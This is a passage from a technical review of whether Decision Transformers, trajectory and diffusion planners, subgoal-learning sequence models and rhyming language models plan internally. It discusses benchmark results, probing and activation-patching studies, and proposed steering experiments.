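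Using the Hopper medium dataset, Kim and colleagues tried to separate the effects of returns, past states and actions by setting each to zero in turn while keeping the current state. The Decision Transformer's performance dropped only slightly in each case. Their own model's performance dropped by more than 40% without the returns or without the past states, but did not drop without the actions.

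Short-range attention is expected in these robot tasks because they are Markovian, meaning that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Choosing the best action therefore requires no memory, though it might still require calculation, as in chess. A transformer could do that calculation in successive layers at the current token, and its attention to the past would look just as short. Long-range attention is not a sign of planning either, since MemoryDT attends to an earlier object simply because the task requires remembering it.

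The attention results are evidence against one form of planning, in which a Decision Transformer makes a plan at one step and keeps it for later steps. Such a plan would be stored in the activations of earlier tokens, which the model can access only through attention. The HalfCheetah and Walker models that performed almost as well without attention cannot have depended on a stored plan. They could still, in principle, make a new plan at every step.

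Atari is less clearly Markovian given the model's inputs, so longer memory may help there. Across eight games, Kim and colleagues' filter averaged 86.2, compared with 62.2 for the Decision Transformer. A hybrid with attention in its last layer averaged 94.7. Nearly all of the hybrid's gain over the filter came from Breakout, where its scores also varied most between training runs. Nobody seems to have examined what the hybrid's last layer retrieves.

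*Toward Explainable Offline RL* (Guiducci, Rizzo and Dimitri, 2025) examines representations in the Elastic Decision Transformer but adds little on planning. It compares three versions of the model, two of them trained with an additional loss meant to mimic curiosity, and reports strong correlations between the geometry of the state vectors and the scores, up to −0.95 for Walker. Each correlation can be reproduced from three points, the averages of the three versions, and with so few points a correlation as strong as −0.95 occurs by chance about one time in five. The vectors also come from the input layer, before the transformer has processed anything.

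### Predictions of the future that training put there

Some recent variants of the Decision Transformer contain predictions of the future because their designers trained them to. In *Trust Guided Decision Transformer*, Gautam, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to detect when an agent's history no longer resembled anything in the recordings. The network predicts the next state from an ordinary Decision Transformer's inputs and the action it took. In a maze task, the network's errors rose during an episode and stayed high. The team calls this network a probe, but it doesn't take the Decision Transformer's activations as input, so its predictions are not evidence about what the Decision Transformer represents.

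The improved model makes the prediction itself, using an extra output trained for the purpose. Before each action, a program discards the history lengths that have recently given poor predictions. A critic then picks the best of the actions proposed from the remaining lengths. The program uses the predictions to help choose between history lengths, not to compare where different actions would lead.

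*DT-JEPA* (Ni, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses predictions more directly. One part of the system learns to predict a compressed description of the coming steps from the history, and the system uses this description instead of a target return to choose the next action. On robot tasks with reward functions not seen in initial training, it averaged 87.3 after some practice, against 66.6 for the return-conditioned version. Without the critic that guided this practice, it still averaged 80.4.

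The predicted future affects the action here, which is one element of look-ahead. But the system predicts how a recorded trajectory with this history would probably continue, rather than predicting what would follow from each available action and choosing between the results. And since the system was trained to make this prediction, the result doesn't show that a model trained only to predict actions would learn to predict the future.

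### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have decoded future states or moves from an ordinary Decision Transformer and then changed them to see whether its behaviour changes to match. The closest results concern other kinds of transformer. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) probes a model of goal-directed behaviour for subgoals that are not labelled in its data, but that model is not return-conditioned. There therefore appears to be no direct evidence for or against internal planning in Decision Transformers.

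Taufeeque and colleagues probed a Sokoban network for the agent's future moves, then used the same probes to steer it. A similar experiment on a Decision Transformer could use many variants of the plus-shaped grid. The layout and the reward at each exit would change every episode, and the model would see both. The recordings would include journeys from the west end to every exit, so that they covered both high and low returns. The model would train only on the usual action loss.

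At the west end, the routes to the south and east exits begin with the same move, so a probe can't decode the later turn just from the model's next action. If the experimenter changes the target return to match a different exit, the decoded turn should change while the robot's first move stays the same.

In the grid experiment, a probe that beat chance would not be enough to show planning. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a probe that read an agent's next five moves from the language model GPT-OSS-20B with 7.3% accuracy, compared with about 0.1% for guessing each move at random. But moves in a grid are seldom independent, since an agent walking east often keeps walking east. The probe also had two layers, so it might have done some of the navigation itself. The grid experiment would therefore need comparison probes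 trained on the raw inputs, on an untrained network, and on a version of the model that never receives a target return.

The probe should cover earlier tokens as well as the current one, because a Decision Transformer might keep partly finished calculations there. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) found that a transformer trained to output the best action from a set of remembered moves stored intermediate results in the tokens for those memories.

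The experimenter then steers the model by adding the direction for a southward turn to the activations at the west end, keeping the target return set for the east exit. If the model uses that information, the robot should walk to the crossing and turn south, and random directions of the same size should rarely have this effect. Because the program feeds the whole history through the network again at every step, the experimenter has to reapply the edit to the west-end tokens each time and leave the later tokens unchanged. If the robot turned east anyway, it would probably be making a new decision at the crossing.

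Even successful steering would not establish whether the model evaluates its route. The wall across the east arm would test this in a layout where the north exit earns the same return. If the model evaluates its route, the decoded route should switch to north, and copying the activations that encode the wall into a run without one should also send the robot north. If this also worked on layouts outside the training data, a memorised response to that particular wall would be a less likely explanation.

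MemoryDT would be an easier first step, because the model already exists. Its first view shows the starting object and both objects at the junction, and its first move is always forward. With the target return fixed, the correct turn depends on a combination of these objects that no linear probe can read from the input vectors. If a linear probe could read the turn from a later layer at the first step, and did much worse on an untrained copy, the trained network would have computed its turn several moves early. If the turn became readable only at the junction, MemoryDT would be improvising, computing the turn only when it was needed.

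## Models that generate whole trajectories

A Decision Transformer outputs one action at a time, so any plan it made would be hidden in its activations. Other models trained on similar recordings output a whole future as a readable sequence of predicted states and actions. Systems built on these models clearly plan in some sense, but it is less clear how much of the planning the network itself does. This is because most of these systems run the network many times for each decision, and some use a separate program to choose among the results.

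### Turning recordings into tokens

The Trajectory Transformer appeared at about the same time as the Decision Transformer. Janner, Li and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, trained a GPT-style transformer with four layers to continue sequences of the form

s₁, a₁, r₁, s₂, a₂, r₂, …

Their transformer works with discrete tokens, so the method bins each number in a state or action separately. A robot with 11 state readings and three motors produces 11 + 3 + 1 = 15 tokens per step, the last for the reward. The bins can have equal widths or hold equal shares of the data. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert recordings, where speeds vary widely, equal-width bins were too coarse to capture precise movements. Switching to equal shares raised the score from 40.8 to 95.0.

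Unlike the Decision Transformer, whose training loss covers only actions, the Trajectory Transformer is trained to predict every token, so it has to learn what usually happens next as well as what the recorded agents usually did. Its predictions of a simulated humanoid's movements still looked realistic after 100 steps, while the researchers could not get a standard one-step model to stay accurate for more than a few dozen. When the full state was visible, a version of the Trajectory Transformer that could look back only one step was about as accurate, so long memory does not explain the advantage.

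### Two ways to rank the same futures

To choose an action, a program runs beam search, a method that language systems use to find likely sentences:

1. The program gives the network the current state and gets probabilities for the next token.
2. It extends every partial sequence it holds with each possible next token.
3. It keeps a fixed number of the highest-ranked sequences and discards the rest.
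4. When the sequences are long enough, it executes the first action of the best one and starts again from the new state.

If the program ranks sequences by likelihood, it imitates the recordings by choosing the most typical continuation. This is ordinary behaviour cloning when each sequence contains only one action. With expert recordings, the likelihood version scored 104 on Hopper and 109 on Walker.

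For offline RL, the model also learns to predict the return-to-go. The program uses likelihood to propose complete steps, and then ranks the partial futures by

predicted rewards so far + predicted return-to-go

The same network can support imitation or planning, depending on how the program ranks its output. Because the candidate actions come from the network's own predictions, the search stays close to the recorded behaviour. A search over arbitrary actions could easily find one that looks good only because the model is wrong about it.

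In the plus-shaped grid, half the recordings from the west end take the side door and half go to the south end, so a likelihood ranking selects one of those two routes. When the program ranks by reward, the side door scores 2. The first step east has a reward of −1 and leads to a cell with a recorded return-to-go of −3, for a total of −4. A search that keeps only one candidate therefore takes the side door. A search that keeps two can continue to the crossing and try the turn to the east. By then its rewards add up to −3 and it has reached a cell with a recorded return-to-go of 9, so this route ranks first with a total of 6. However, the search can try the turn only if the network proposes it, and the network may assign it a very low probability after a walk from the west.

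Value estimates from TD learning would make the search easier. They would put the value of the first cell to the east at 7, so the right route would score −1 + 7 = 6 from the first step. Janner and colleagues found that they needed such estimates in AntMaze, where the only reward comes at the goal. When they ranked futures with a Q-function from the TD method IQL, the Trajectory Transformer averaged 84.0. The Decision Transformer averaged 11.8 and IQL alone averaged 63.2, so the search added about 20 points to IQL's score.

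On the Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah tasks, the version without a Q-function averaged 78.9, against 77.6 for CQL and 74.7 for the Decision Transformer. Differences this small are common on these benchmarks.

Only the decoding program compares possible futures. One forward pass of the network gives only the probabilities of the next token. The network might anticipate later steps to compute those probabilities, but the benchmarks do not test this.

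### Denoising a whole plan at once

Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, built planning into trajectory generation. Their model, Diffuser, is a diffusion model, a type best known from image generators. During training, it learns to predict the random noise added to recorded trajectories. To generate a new trajectory, it starts with pure noise and removes it in many small steps. The trajectory is a table with one column per time step, and each denoising step revises all the columns together. A goal at the end of the plan can therefore influence the beginning, which is difficult for a model that generates strictly forwards in time.

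One way to steer Diffuser uses a second network, J, which estimates the return of a partly denoised trajectory. At each denoising step, the program computes

next trajectory = μ + α Σ ∇J(μ) + random noise

Here μ is the slightly cleaner trajectory that Diffuser proposes, ∇J(μ) is the direction in which the estimated return rises fastest, Σ is the amount of noise at that step, and α sets how strongly the gradient shifts the trajectory. This procedure evaluates predicted consequences, but it gradually improves one plan rather than comparing several.

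The other way is to fix the endpoints. Throughout denoising, the program overwrites the first column with the current state and the last with the goal. The network fills in the columns between them, much as an image model fills in a missing part of a photograph.

Janner and colleagues tested this second method in Maze2D, where a ball has to reach a distant goal and gets no reward on the way. On a scale where a reference controller scores 100, Diffuser averaged 119.5 and IQL 47.0. When the goal changed in every episode, Diffuser averaged 129.4 and IQL 16.9. A conventional planner with a perfect simulation of the maze averaged only 21.5 in that test, so accurate predictions alone were not enough to score well.

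The team also put Diffuser's predictions into a conventional planner of this kind, and the combination did no better than random. With the Trajectory Transformer, by contrast, an ordinary search could use the network's predictions. Diffuser seems to need the repeated denoising to produce useful plans.

### How local pieces can form a new route

Diffuser can also combine recordings. Janner and colleagues trained it only on straight-line journeys, and it generated V-shaped ones by joining two lines where they crossed.

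They attribute this to the network's limited receptive field, the part of the input that can affect a given output. Diffuser uses convolutions over time, so within one denoising step, the prediction for each moment depends only on nearby moments. Suppose the receptive field in the plus-shaped grid covered two neighbouring cells. The recordings include steps from the west arm to the crossing and from the crossing to the east arm, so every two-cell part of a route from west to east would appear in them. A three-cell field would cover the west arm, the crossing and the east arm together, a sequence that no recording contains. The fixed start and goal still affect the middle of the route, because each denoising step spreads their influence a little further.

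The 2025 paper *Improving Trajectory Stitching with Flow Models* supports this explanation. It compares a transformer that receives the start and goal directly with a convolutional network that has them filled in at the ends of the plan. Only the convolutional network could join pieces of training examples to connect a new start and goal. Direct access to the endpoints encourages a model to reproduce whole training examples, because in training the endpoints identify which example to reproduce.

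The Maze2D scores are weaker evidence of stitching than the V-shaped routes. The controller that produced the training data travelled between random locations, and Ghugare and colleagues found that the standard maze tests hardly require stitching. The scores do show that Diffuser can generate a long, usable route.

### What makes diffusion planners work

Later diffusion planners differed in so many ways that it was hard to tell which choices mattered. Lu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, trained and evaluated more than 6,000 models. They first searched for the best overall design, then changed one component at a time.

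The best design, Diffusion Veteran, generates many plans from the current state without guiding them towards a high return. A critic trained on recorded returns scores the plans and picks the best. A third network, an inverse dynamics model, predicts which action leads from the current state to the next state in that plan.

Overall, choosing among unguided plans worked better than guiding a plan towards a high return. The exception was Kitchen, a set of tasks for a robot arm, where one form of guidance did slightly better. Most of the Kitchen recordings are far from optimal, and Lu and colleagues suggest that unguided sampling needs data with a good share of near-optimal behaviour. Including only every few steps in the plan helped in almost all cases, since a plan of the same length then reached further ahead.

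A transformer beat the usual convolutional network on eight of nine standard D4RL tasks, and its attention often reached distant parts of the plan. This seems to conflict with the idea that a limited receptive field is an advantage. But these tasks seldom require combining recordings in new ways, so a model can do well on them by reproducing long recorded patterns. One transformer layer was enough only for the simplest maze, though adding more did not always help.

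To see what planning adds, the team compared planners with diffusion policies, which generate only the next action. DQL is a diffusion policy that learns with the help of a TD-trained Q-function:

| Method | Kitchen | AntMaze | Maze2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 48.7 | 57.1 | 47.0 |
| Diffuser | 54.1 | 13.3 | 119.5 |
| DQL (replication) | 60.3 | 80.5 | 159.8 |
| Diffusion Veteran | 83.8 | 83.2 | 163.6 |

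Lu and colleagues conclude that planning suits all three groups of tasks, while diffusion policies are better for the running robots. The table supports this clearly only for Kitchen. In the mazes, DQL came within four points of the best planner without generating future states. It could use stored values, as the TD learner did in the grid.

### From short recordings to long plans

The stitching datasets in OGBench, a newer collection of goal-reaching tasks, are a harder test. Each recorded journey covers at most four blocks of a maze, but test journeys cover up to 30, so a model cannot complete the longer ones by reproducing a single recording.

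*Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (Luo, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) introduced CompDiffuser, which splits a long plan into overlapping pieces. A single network learns from the short recordings to denoise one piece given the noisy edges of the pieces on either side. At test time, the network also receives the start for the first piece and the goal for the last. It denoises the pieces together so that they adjust to one another, and a program then merges them. To give a sense of scale, the method in *Energy-based Compositional Diffusion Planning* (2026) joins nine pieces of 160 steps into a plan of 992 steps in the largest maze for the four-legged robot.

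CompDiffuser finds a route without value estimates. It succeeded in every attempt on the ball mazes that Ghugare and colleagues designed to require stitching. A Decision Transformer succeeded in at most 65% of attempts there, even with extra training examples from Ghugare and colleagues' method.

The pieces don't always fit together. If one piece passes an obstacle on the left and the next passes it on the right, combining them can send the path through the obstacle. In *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning*, Lee, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined CompDiffuser's plans for five journeys in the largest AntMaze. Depending on the journey, 15% to 60% of the plans avoided the walls.

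Three newer methods address this without retraining the network:

- **CDGS**, from *Compositional Diffusion with Guided Search for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026), repeatedly generates many candidates, ranks them and discards the worst.
- **RCD**, from Lee and colleagues, adds noise to a draft plan and lets the network remove it. A path that resembles the recordings comes back almost unchanged, but an implausible one does not. RCD pushes the draft in the direction that reduces this change and makes the overlapping pieces agree.
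- **MCDC**, from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Marginal-Preserving Coupled Diffusion Composition for Long-Horizon Planning*, starts neighbouring pieces from similar noise so that they are more likely to choose the same side.

In a simplified case with two equally likely sides, neighbouring pieces with independent noise agree half the time. If their noise has a correlation of χ, they agree with a probability of

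1/2 + arcsin(χ)/π

MCDC's main setting gives two pieces in the middle of the chain a correlation of 0.55, which raises the probability to about 69%.

The table shows success rates in percent. HIQL learns values by a form of TD learning and uses them to set subgoals. The MCDC column comes from Zhang and colleagues and the others from Lee and colleagues. Both teams ran CompDiffuser, and their results for these tasks were within three points of each other:

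| OGBench task | HIQL | CompDiffuser | CDGS | MCDC | RCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, giant maze | 0 | 69 | 74 | 78 | 100 |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze | 2 | 67 | 83 | 77 | 89 |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 3 | 44 | 35 | 55 | 62 |
| Four-legged robot moving a ball | 15 | 69 | 61 | 83 | 72 |

Luo and colleagues originally reported 67% for CompDiffuser on the humanoid task, so small differences on that task may not be meaningful. But every diffusion method in the table scores far higher than HIQL. RCD also plans quickly, taking about five seconds to make a plan for the four-legged robot in the giant maze, compared with 57 seconds for CDGS.

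Stitching can also happen before the planner trains, as in the data-based repairs for the Decision Transformer. Lee and Choi (2025), in *State-Covering Trajectory Stitching for Diffusion Planners*, joined recorded segments into long artificial trajectories, using a distance measure learned with TD learning to find segments that fit together. An existing planner, Hierarchical Diffuser, had never succeeded in the giant mazes when trained on the original recordings, but with the new data it reached 100% success with the ball and 87% with the four-legged robot.

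### Whether the agent follows its plan

Diffusion Veteran makes new plans after every move and uses only the next state of the plan it chooses. The later states still affect the action, because the critic scores the whole plan and so determines which next state the agent aims for. Diffuser also replans after each action when pursuing a high return, but in Maze2D it made one plan at the start and followed it to the end.

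Diffuser can replan frequently by revising its previous plan instead of starting from scratch. Janner and colleagues added a little noise to the previous plan and denoised it again. On Walker, this took a tenth of the usual denoising steps and reduced performance only slightly.

CompDiffuser replans only when the agent has strayed too far from its current plan. Lee and colleagues measured how much this contributes in the giant mazes:

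| Task | CompDiffuser, one plan | CompDiffuser, replanning | RCD, one plan | RCD, replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 55% | 69% | 98% | 100% |
| Four-legged robot | 29% | 67% | 69% | 89% |

Replanning more than doubled CompDiffuser's success rate with the four-legged robot, so many of its first plans were not good enough to follow to the end. RCD's plans were better and succeeded 69% of the time without revision. In those successful runs, positions chosen at the start guided the robot through the whole journey.

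The connection between plan and action is unusually clear here. The network that moves the robot's legs receives only the robot's current state and a target position from the plan, so the final goal can affect the robot's movements only through the plan.

However, the plan does not determine every detail of the movement. *DPDP* (2026) points out that an inverse dynamics model learns from the recordings, so it tends to choose the action the recorded agents used most often to get from one state to the next. Ranking whole plans does not correct this bias, because it never compares different actions for the same step. Leaving the leg movements to such a model can still help. When Luo and colleagues had CompDiffuser plan the robot's joint positions and velocities as well as its route, success in the giant maze fell from 65% to 28%.

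### What happens inside the network

A model that only generates a future trajectory has not necessarily evaluated it, and may even have copied it from its training data. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025) found that diffusion policies often reproduced recorded trajectories almost exactly, and still produced close copies when the input was unlike anything in training. Those policies generate actions rather than long state plans, but they show that a model can produce coherent output from memorized data. CompDiffuser's long routes cannot be copies of whole recordings, though each short piece might be.

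Systems that score several futures come closer to meeting the three conditions for planning that Bush and colleagues set out. The Trajectory Transformer with reward ranking and Diffusion Veteran both generate possible futures, evaluate them and act on the best. In each case the complete system plans, and the network supplies the candidates. In Diffuser, the network's role is harder to separate from the rest of the system's, because a program stores the draft plan and calls the network repeatedly, but the network computes each revision.

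None of these systems resembles a network that keeps a plan in its own activations, which is what Bush and colleagues looked for in their Sokoban agents. Like DT-JEPA, they are trained to predict the future, so they provide no evidence about what a network trained only to choose actions would learn.

The test with a new wall would expose another limit of CompDiffuser's maze planner, which works with positions and does not receive a map. Its only information about the walls comes from where the recorded agents went. If someone blocked a corridor, the planner would still generate routes through it. A separate program could reject those routes until the network generated one that avoided the blockage, but the evaluation would then happen outside the network.

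*Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of three diffusion models that plan a car's path. Using only activations from the first denoising step, the probes chose better paths than random selection among candidates for the same scene. So the activations contain information about how good a path will be well before the path is complete. Only an intervention on those activations could show whether the planner uses this information to improve the path.

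## Hidden subgoals in models trained on agents' behaviour

Diffuser and the Trajectory Transformer predict futures because their designers trained them to. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues tested whether a model might come to represent an agent's future goals without such training. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, they trained models to predict the next step in recordings of agents pursuing a series of subgoals. The recordings contained no rewards or subgoal labels, so the models are not return-conditioned.

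### Two tasks with unlabelled subgoals

In the simpler task, an agent moves around a 7-by-7 grid with eight coloured cells and four walls. The positions of the cells and walls change randomly between episodes. The agent has to step on certain colours in order, and stepping on the wrong colour ends the episode. The colours form four pairs, A to D. Each pair is one subgoal, and the agent always visits its two colours one after the other. Every recorded agent completes three subgoals, such as A, C and B, by the shortest routes. The model receives the layout and the agent's position, but has to infer the agent's current subgoal from its moves.

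The other task puts the four-legged ant robot on a 4-by-4 board with four colours and one wall. Each colour is a subgoal by itself, and the model has to control the robot's eight joints.

The team trained a six-layer transformer on the grid and a state-space model, which is a type of recurrent network, on the ant. Both models minimise

−log p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ) − λ log p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ)

where o is an observation and a is an action. The second term, which a standard Decision Transformer lacks, trains the model to predict the next observation, and λ sets how much this counts. In the grid λ was at most 0.01, but with the ant it was 10. Some weight on this term helped in the later experiments, and a few grid models with very little of it never learned usable subgoals, although the team suspects that this is peculiar to the environment.

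The test tasks require longer sequences in new orders. The grid agent has to complete six subgoals (A, B, C, D, A, B) instead of three, and the ant has to visit four colours instead of three. No recording contains any of the transitions these tasks require. In the grid recordings, for example, A is always followed by C or D and never by B.

### Reading the current subgoal

The team trained linear probes to predict the agent's current subgoal from the grid transformer's activations at each time step. Accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% roughly halfway through the network, compared with 25% for guessing. The probe also assigned more probability to the correct subgoal as the agent's moves revealed more about it. Probes near the output layer did worse on models trained for more than 100,000 steps, perhaps because the last layers specialise in predicting the next move.

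The early layers provide a partial baseline, since their activations mostly reflect the current observation. Kobayashi and colleagues report no comparison with an untrained network or with arbitrary labels.

The list of recorded tasks suggests a more demanding baseline. Once an agent has stepped on the first colour of a pair, it must be heading for the second, so its subgoal is certain for about half of the episode. At the start, all four subgoals are equally likely, and after each completed subgoal only two can follow. Consider an observer who remembers which colours the agent has visited but ignores the direction in which it is moving. If all six legs of the journey take equally long, this observer would be right about

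(3 × 1 + 1/4 + 2 × 1/2) / 6 ≈ 71%

of the time. The probe does worse than that. It therefore misses much of what the history reveals, and the information it does find could be a record of the colours already visited.

### Inferring a goal and planning to reach one

Even if the model did infer subgoals from the agent's movements, this would not be planning. A planner starts with a goal and chooses moves that would achieve it. An observer also needs to know which moves suit which goal, but it uses that knowledge to infer the goal that would explain the agent's moves, without having to choose any itself.

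An agent's behaviour often provides too little evidence to identify its goal reliably. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) includes a near-ideal observer that knows how the agents choose their paths. It identified the right goal 34.8% of the time after seeing half of a journey, and 67.7% after seeing 90% of it. A probe may therefore have low accuracy early in an episode even if the model has inferred the goal as well as the evidence allows.

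Inferring an agent's goals directly helps a model trained to imitate that agent. If the model infers that the agent is heading for a blue cell, it can predict the next move more accurately and so reduce its loss. We would therefore expect such a model to contain information about subgoals whether or not it plans.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) makes a similar argument about language models. A probe could predict many future tokens of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, but counting requires no planning. For planning, the paper therefore requires a representation of a future word to cause both that word and earlier words that lead up to it. The equivalent in the grid would be a representation of a subgoal that causes the agent to walk towards that subgoal.

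### Writing a subgoal into the network

Kobayashi and colleagues tested this kind of influence with what they call controllers. A controller is a matrix U that changes the residual stream e between two layers:

e ← e + Ue

The team froze the model and trained one controller matrix for each subgoal, using recordings labelled with the subgoals. Training adjusted each matrix to make the recorded actions more likely while agents were pursuing its subgoal. The team then switched the controllers on in the order the test task required. The model completed the new, longer sequences at a high rate without retraining.

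This is a form of stitching, and it had to overcome the same problem that the Decision Transformer faces at the crossing of the plus-shaped grid. After the agent completes A, the recordings lead only to C or D, so the controller for B has to override what the model would predict from its history.

Most of the skill seems to come from the model rather than the controllers. The controller for a given subgoal is the same matrix in every episode, even though the walls and colours move, so it is unlikely to compute a route by itself. The model's remaining layers probably turn the subgoal into moves that suit the layout. Controllers also handled the new sequences better when the underlying model had trained for longer.

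The controllers worked best in the middle of the network, whereas the probes could decode the subgoal from the middle almost to the end. The network may already have converted the subgoal into a next move by the later layers, so changing the subgoal there would be too late to affect that move.

### Learning when to switch

The team also built a metacontroller, a second network that learns to produce controllers without subgoal labels. It has four parts:

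1. An encoder reads the model's activations over a complete recorded episode, including the future, and proposes a code of eight numbers at each time step.
2. A gate outputs a number β between 0 and 1, using only the past.
3. The gate mixes the proposal p with the previous code: zₜ = βₜpₜ + (1 − βₜ)zₜ₋₁. When β is 0 the old code stays in force, and when β is 1 the new one replaces it.
4. A decoder turns the code z into a controller matrix.

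Training rewards accurate prediction of the recorded actions and penalises codes that carry a lot of information. It is therefore efficient to send a new code only when the agent takes up a new subgoal, because that is when prediction requires new information about the future. Although no term in the loss penalised switching itself, the trained gate stayed near 0 and jumped to nearly 1 when the subgoal changed.

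This worked only when the underlying model was already trained and frozen. When the team trained the model and metacontroller together, the gate usually switched only once, at the start of the episode. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that learning to predict actions had already organised the model's activations around the subgoals.

The codes had a weaker effect than the controllers trained with labels. The team collected codes that had been active when the ant reached a particular colour, then applied them in other situations. Applying such a code partway through an episode raised the rate at which the ant reached the corresponding colour from 23% to 36%. For a transition that never occurs in the recordings, success rose from 10% to 24%. These codes came from random sampling, which may explain some of the failures.

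### Reinforcement learning on subgoals instead of actions

In the last experiment, the agent had to discover the order of the subgoals for itself. It received a reward of 1 for completing the whole test sequence and nothing otherwise.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's action probabilities, failed because only about one in a million sampled episodes completed the sequence, so the model almost never received a reward. It kept producing the kinds of sequences found in the recordings it was trained on, which contain none of the transitions it needed.

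The alternative, "internal RL", replaces the encoder that sees the future with a new policy network that sees only the past. This policy chooses a code, the metacontroller turns it into a controller, and the choice stays in force until the gate signals a switch. Reinforcement learning changes only the new policy. Internal RL achieved a high success rate on both tasks, while none of the other methods learned the tasks within a million episodes. (For the ant, the reported rates are relative to an expert that completed the test task in 70% of its attempts.)

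This makes the search much smaller. If every code led reliably to one of the four subgoals, a random sequence of six codes would be right for the grid roughly once in 4⁶ = 4,096 attempts, and a random sequence of four would be right for the ant roughly once in 4⁴ = 256. Each choice of subgoal also covers many moves, so there are far fewer decisions to reinforce.

The gate was essential to this. A version that chose a new code at every time step also started with a relatively high success rate but did not improve. When the team had trained the model and metacontroller together, success stayed close to zero. CompILE, an earlier method that finds reusable routines in unlabelled recordings, also failed.

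### What chooses the sequence

The controllers give good evidence that the model holds reusable routines for reaching subgoals. There is weaker evidence that it infers which subgoal a recorded agent is pursuing, because the probes could be reading a record of past visits. Neither ability involves choosing a sequence of subgoals by predicting its outcome, and in every experiment something outside the original model made that choice:

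| Experiment | What chose the subgoals | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers switched on in order | The experimenters | The known solution |
| Training the metacontroller | An encoder that saw the whole episode | What the recorded agent went on to do |
| Internal RL | A new policy network | Rewards from earlier attempts |

In internal RL, the added policy chooses the sequence, but it doesn't need to forecast the results of each one. The correct order of colours was the same in every test episode, so the policy could learn it by trial and error and then repeat it. In this respect it resembles the TD learner in the plus-shaped grid. The original model had never received a reward, so it had no basis for choosing one order over another.

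Kobayashi and colleagues describe a controlled model as executing a long-horizon plan, and present their results as evidence that next-step predictors can form plans. This is reasonable if a plan means a course of action that the model keeps to for many steps. Keeping to a course of action does not meet the three conditions of Bush and colleagues, which also require an agent to evaluate its plans.

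The model may still plan within a single routine. Walls and wrong colours often block the direct path to a cell, so the model must find a way around them in a layout it has not seen before. It might represent the route in advance, or have learned which direction is best from each kind of position. The team probed only for subgoals, not for the cells along the way, and did not try steering the agent to the same colour by another route.

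The model might not store its subgoal from one step to the next, either. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, examined a language model working through a coding task with several parts. The outputs of a few attention heads encoded the next subgoal for as long as the model was working on it. This is puzzling because a transformer cannot carry a state forward for more tokens than it has layers left. The researchers propose that the model keeps rereading the task, compares it with the progress so far and works on what remains. The grid transformer has no task description to reread, but it could infer the subgoal afresh at every step from the agent's past moves. The ant's state-space model is recurrent, so it could store the subgoal instead.

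### Readable rhymes that most language models do not use

In the subgoal experiments, the team trained the controllers separately from the probes and did not steer the model along the directions the probes had found. The experiments show that the model can follow a subgoal that someone writes into it, but they do not establish whether it ordinarily uses the information the probes detected.

Language models show such a gap. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet and trained probes to predict the word that would end the second line. If the first line ended in "fright", for example, the second might end in "night". The key position was the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

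The first probes, trained on general text, served as a control. Their accuracy fell steadily with distance, and eight tokens ahead they did no better than a baseline that used only how common each token was. The rhyming word comes about eight tokens after the line break on average, yet the couplet probes predicted it far better than the control probes predicted tokens at that distance. The couplet probes were also more accurate at the line break than at the first token of the second line. This advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest Gemma-3 model to 38 in the largest, and also appeared in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models.

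Ma and Rui then used activation patching to test whether the models relied on this information. They copied activations from a run whose first line ended differently, for example in "fear" instead of "fright", and measured how often the second line then rhymed with the other word. The table shows the results of patching every layer at once, either at the last word of the first line or at the line break:

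| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B depended strongly on the information at the line break. The others apparently kept using the first line's last word, even when a probe could predict the rhyme from the line break.

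In Gemma-3-27B, the influence moved from the last word to the line break around layer 30 of 62. Changing the whole residual stream at the line break in the best single layer switched the rhyme in 63% of attempts. Ma and Rui then isolated the information that five attention heads carried from the last word to the line break. Changing only this information switched the rhyme in 57% of attempts, while doing the same with randomly chosen heads had no effect.

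These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for the 63% figure runs from 48% to 78%. The patching tests also counted any word with the new rhyme as a success. Gemma-3-27B might therefore carry forward only the sound and choose the word when it reaches the end of the line.

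## Internal maps in maze and board-game sequence models

Most of the language models that Ma and Rui tested held information about an upcoming rhyme without using it. Researchers have found sequence models for games and mazes that do use the information a probe can read from them. But that information describes the current board or the layout of the maze, not the model's own future moves.

### A board reconstructed from a list of moves

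In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer only on lists of moves. Each of the 60 playable squares was one token, and nothing in the input indicated which squares were neighbours. The main dataset held 20 million games of random legal moves.

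On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. A second model was trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so it could not have been relying on memorised games.

The owner of a square depends on the whole sequence of moves, because discs can change colour many times. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Small two-layer probes were wrong on as few as 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same probes on an untrained network. But linear probes were wrong on at least 20%, so the two-layer probes may have been computing part of the board state themselves.

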